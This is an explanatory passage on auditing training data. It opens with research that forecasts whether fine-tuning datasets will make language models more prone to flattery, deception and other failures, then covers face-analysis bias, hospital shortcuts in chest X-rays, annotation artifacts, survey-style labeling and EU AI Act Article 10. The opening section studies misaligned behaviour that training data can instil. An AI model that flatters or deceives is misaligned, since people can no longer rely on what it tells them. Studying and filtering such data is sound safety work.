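These audits may have recorded the wrong things. Counts of topics and words may miss a pattern that a fuller description would capture, such as how consistently the examples encourage bad behavior. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, including flattery and deception. Before training, a forecaster had to predict whether a given dataset would make a given failure clearly more common in a given model.

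Leading language models did badly when shown 100 of the training examples and asked how likely a failure was to appear after training. Such forecasts are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45.

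Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that used a more specific description of the data. One language model searched the whole dataset for patterns that might corrupt a model and wrote a short report. Another rated how deliberate and consistent the push toward each failure was in the data. The highest rating served as a measure of how broadly the effect might spread. A simple statistical model combined the ratings with how often each failure had appeared in other runs and how prone the target model already was to it.

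This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets, with a mean squared error of 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give an error of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers, its AUROC rose to 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate. Much of the improvement therefore came from the description of the data and the record of past runs, which supports the reply.

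The result need not conflict with Paulo and colleagues' failure to find visible properties that explain influence. They compared examples within datasets that made every model misaligned, whereas Chen and colleagues compared whole datasets and found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of failure. A reader may be able to recognize a corrupting dataset without being able to tell which of its examples do the most damage.

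Using the forecasts to filter training data was harder. Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining data did as well as or better than models trained on data filtered by other methods, but the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations, their advantage over models trained on the unfiltered data was within the margin of error. All the datasets were for fine-tuning, and most had about 1,000 examples.

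The forecaster also needs someone to name the failure first, and a list of 16 probably wouldn't have included goblins. Bhalla and colleagues' method doesn't need such a list, because it describes the data by the features the model computes. It predicted general changes well but was less accurate for changes tied to rare prompts, and it requires access to the model's internal activity. Both methods also have to consider the whole training set, because Qwen3-8B learned German from the German-speaking teacher's 5,000 lists only when it also trained on ordinary lists.

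## Which failures would a check for representative data catch?

An auditor checks whether data is representative by choosing properties, such as age or region, and comparing their shares in the data and in the target population. This check will not catch a fault that leaves those shares unchanged. Documented failures in face analysis, chest X-rays and language data show how much the result depends on which properties the auditor chooses.

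### Too few faces of one kind

Several companies sell programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of them on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They chose these countries to include many people with very dark or very light skin. All three programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on anyone else.

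| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks of the time would have hidden much of this gap. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A. If IBM's program had kept its error rate for each group on a test set with IJB-A's proportions, its overall error rate would have been 5.1%, compared with 12.1% on the parliamentarians.

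The closest survey error is undercoverage, although the benchmarks did include some darker-skinned women, but too few. A check would have found the shortage only by counting skin type and gender together. About 52% of the people in Adience were women, so a count by gender alone would have missed it. The result also depends on which population the data is compared with. If 4% of a company's customers were darker-skinned women, IJB-A's share of darker-skinned women would be representative in the miniature sense, but IBM's program would still misclassify a third of those customers.

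The companies had not published their training data, so the audit showed that the errors were unequal, but not why. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Microsoft said that it had broadened its data and improved its classifier, so its lower error rate can't be attributed to the data alone.

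A larger audit is some further evidence that coverage was the problem. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Many programs wrongly matched East Asian faces more often than white ones, but several programs developed in China did not. Their developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on, though their methods may also have differed in other ways.

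### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A sampling frame can also combine sources that differ in ways the designers never meant the model to use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUROC for ranking patients with pneumonia above those without it was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

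The training X-rays came from two sources with very different pneumonia rates, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases but only 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one gives an AUROC of about 0.86 without using any information from the lungs. Networks could easily have learned to do this, because a network trained to recognize the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue to the hospital was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

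These data could have passed a check of age, sex and diagnosis. A patient's hospital did predict pneumonia in this group, so even a random sample from the two hospitals would have kept the shortcut. An auditor could have found this link by tabulating diagnosis against hospital, and rebalancing the data could then have weakened it. An auditor who defined the target population as patients at every hospital that might use the model would also have noticed that the data covered only two.

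Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The networks were almost perfect on held-out images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on text markers and on the edges of the pictures. This is a coverage error in the strict sense, because an uninfected patient from the first collection could not appear in the data. A table of infection status by source would reveal the missing combination, but separate counts of infections and sources would not.

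### Correct labels that the wording gives away

Language data can contain a shortcut even when the labels are right and the sources are mixed evenly. In SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, as they do in MultiNLI. Its creators showed paid workers a photo's caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

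Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions. It chose the correct label for 67% of the SNLI pairs, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. It could do this because workers often wrote "nobody" or said that the people were sleeping to contradict a caption, and used general words such as "outdoors" to write something true. On MultiNLI, such a classifier was right about 53% of the time.

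The researchers then kept only the test pairs that this classifier got wrong. The best of three models that did read the captions scored 72.7% on those pairs, compared with 86.5% on the full test. Some of the remaining pairs may be harder for other reasons, so the drop doesn't measure only how much the model relied on the workers' habits.

The nearest survey error is measurement error, but this problem only loosely resembles it, because measurement error produces wrong records and most of these labels were correct. The fault was in how the questions shaped the sentences workers wrote. A representativeness check would have missed it, since the instructions made the three labels equally common, and a collection with the same topics as everyday English could contain the same writing habits. Recruiting a more representative group of workers would not obviously have helped either, because anyone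 in a hurry might write "nobody". Training a classifier on part of the input is an easy way to find the problem, but it shows only that the data allow a shortcut, not whether a particular model uses it.

### Treating labeling as a survey

Survey researchers have long studied how a question's design affects the answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that developers should apply this knowledge when they collect labels. They write that survey respondents often satisfice, giving an acceptable answer with little effort. A worker who writes "nobody" to contradict caption after caption may be doing the same.

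Their best evidence is an experiment by Kern and colleagues, who asked people to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Labelers who answered the two questions on separate screens applied both labels more often than those who answered on a single screen. Survey researchers would have expected this, because people given one long list of options tend to pick the first reasonable ones and skip the rest. Models trained on the labels from separate screens also did better on several measures.

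Beck and colleagues found that labelers flagged a tweet less often when it came later in the sequence, though they could not tell whether boredom, practice or comparison with earlier tweets was responsible. Showing labelers a suggested answer speeds up the work but can make them overlook its mistakes. Many of the other parallels that Eckman and colleagues draw are still hypotheses. When labelers had a "don't know" option, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same, so one expected problem did not appear.

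None of these effects changes which tweets are in the dataset, so comparing the tweets with a population of tweets would miss them. An auditor could find some of them by examining the labelers and their instructions. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which conservative labelers were less likely to flag anti-Black language, and people in the United States were more likely than people in India to see a bird in an ambiguous picture. The people who labeled the fine-tuning data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Selection bias arises if the traits that lead people to take labeling work also affect the labels they give.

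Weighting can correct part of this. Suppose eight people under 40 and two older people judge a comment. Two of the younger people and both of the older ones call it toxic, so the unweighted share is 40%. If half the population is over 40, weighting each age group by its share of the population gives 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 100%, or 62.5%, and the majority label changes to toxic. A real study would need more than two older people. Eckman (2025) outlines PAIR, a method that calculates such weights from the labelers' characteristics and repeats labeled examples to match the population.

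The effect of these weights should last longer in training than that of the weights on cats and dogs described earlier. A network can fit every cat and dog, but it cannot give one comment both labels, so the balance between copies with different labels continues to matter. The method works only if developers record the traits that affect the labels, but some online workers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy.

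### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, mostly the companies that develop them, to check their data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, data for training, validation (choosing between models) and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the provider intends to use the system, and reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting as far as the purpose requires. Several datasets may meet these standards in combination.

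Article 10 also requires providers to state what they assume the data measure and represent, look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps. The Act's preamble applies "sufficiently representative" to the labels as well (*Recital 67*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), so its aims cover the problems that Eckman and colleagues describe. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties of its own.

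The article does not define "sufficiently representative". Chasalow and Levy call expressions like this, which combine several meanings, "suitcase words". The article's references to purpose and setting suggest that the data should cover the places where the system will work and the people there. A provider could also argue that the data should have the same proportions as that population, and the two readings can require opposite changes to the same dataset.

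An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or certain kinds of biometric analysis. It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. A chest X-ray classifier would normally be high-risk as a medical device, and a program that sorts people by gender from their faces would probably count as biometric analysis. A research model for sentence pairs would not be high-risk. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, the rules apply only to its test data.

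As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Commission may relax Article 10 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and machinery will have its AI requirements set through its own regulation.

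The same amendment moved a permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers may use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A provider who wants to measure errors by ethnic group may need this permission.

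Harmonised standards could make the requirement more concrete, because a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on October 21, 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. The others were still in development, so providers had no official benchmark for how representative their data had to be.

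### What a provider could show

A careful provider could assemble a good deal of evidence without waiting for a standard.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the target population and of how cases entered the data | Which people, places and devices had a chance of appearing | Whether the provider considered every property that matters |
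| Group shares, counted singly and in combination | Shortages, such as too few darker-skinned women | How accurate the model is for each group |
| A table of labels by source | Links such as the one between hospital and pneumonia | Links with properties nobody recorded |
| Instructions, labelers' characteristics and repeated labels | How far the labels depend on the question and the labeler | Whether the wording of an example gives its label away |
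| Results on a random test set from the target population | The average error, with a margin | Which rule produces the correct answers |

With all five, the provider could rule out the shortage in the face benchmarks and the imbalance between hospitals. But the provider could not show which rule the network had learned when several fit the data, a problem called underspecification. For a language model trained on preference data, forecasts of what the model will learn could provide information that topic counts do not.

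*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) divides the gap between the learned function and the ideal one into three parts. Approximation error arises if no setting of the model could match the ideal. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample, and optimization error arises if training does not find the best available setting. Representative data mainly reduce estimation error, and only for the population they represent. Delseny and colleagues, an industry working group that includes engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, also list data quality and representativeness as one of seven main challenges for certification, along with others such as robustness and explainability.

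The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems go beyond Article 10. Regulation 2026/1744 describes them as a response to several dangers, including bias, unpredictable behavior and poor robustness. Providers will therefore need to test the finished model however representative their data are.

### Tests of the finished model

Reporting results by subgroup would have revealed the failures on darker-skinned women at once, but it requires group labels, which may be sensitive, and large samples. Two genders, six skin types and five age bands make 60 groups. Hoeffding's bound requires 738 cases per group for a 5-point margin, or 44,280 in total. Testing 60 groups at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag about three of them on average, even if the model treated everyone equally. Subgroup results can also miss a shortcut that works equally well for every group. The pneumonia network could have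 had similar scores for men and women at Mount Sinai and the NIH while using the hospital to make predictions for both.

A test set with many conflict cases can show how much the model depends on a particular shortcut, but only if the developer already suspects that shortcut. For pneumonia, these cases would be healthy patients from Mount Sinai and sick patients from the NIH. The data contained tens of thousands of healthy Mount Sinai patients but only about 1,300 sick NIH patients, so most of the work is in finding the sick NIH patients. Artificial conflict cases are easier to obtain but can be misleading, as with the earlier pictures that mixed one animal's shape with another's skin.

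A developer can train the model several times with different seeds without collecting new data or guessing which shortcut it might learn. If the resulting models disagree on unusual inputs, the training data did not determine which rule they learned. Each run costs as much as the original, so for the largest models most developers could afford to repeat only the fine-tuning. A few runs can easily miss a rare failure. If one run in ten learns a bad rule, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will learn it, and a developer needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the model learned the intended rule, since all the CoinRun agents learned the same wrong one, which was to run to the right.

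Data from a new source can expose a shortcut nobody thought of, as the Indiana X-rays did. To run this check, the developer needs access to another institution's records, permission to use them and labels made in a comparable way. Testing on thousands of X-rays from one hospital still covers only one hospital. If a model fails at one hospital in five, a test at a single randomly chosen hospital will miss the problem 80% of the time, and tests at ten will miss it 11% of the time. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals and found a significant drop in only three. The shortcut may also work at the new source, so the test would miss it. When accuracy does fall, the cause may be unclear because the patients, scanners and labeling may all differ.

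A tester can separate such causes by changing one feature at a time. Erasing only the metal marker from an X-ray shows whether the marker affects the network's answer. Comparing each image with its own altered copy also removes the variation between patients, so a few hundred pairs can be informative. The editing takes skill, and it may leave traces that themselves affect the network. Redundant cues are harder to test. A network that can recognize the hospital from either the marker or the scanner's contrast may give the same answer when the tester removes only one, so the tester would have to remove both at once to discover that the hospital matters.
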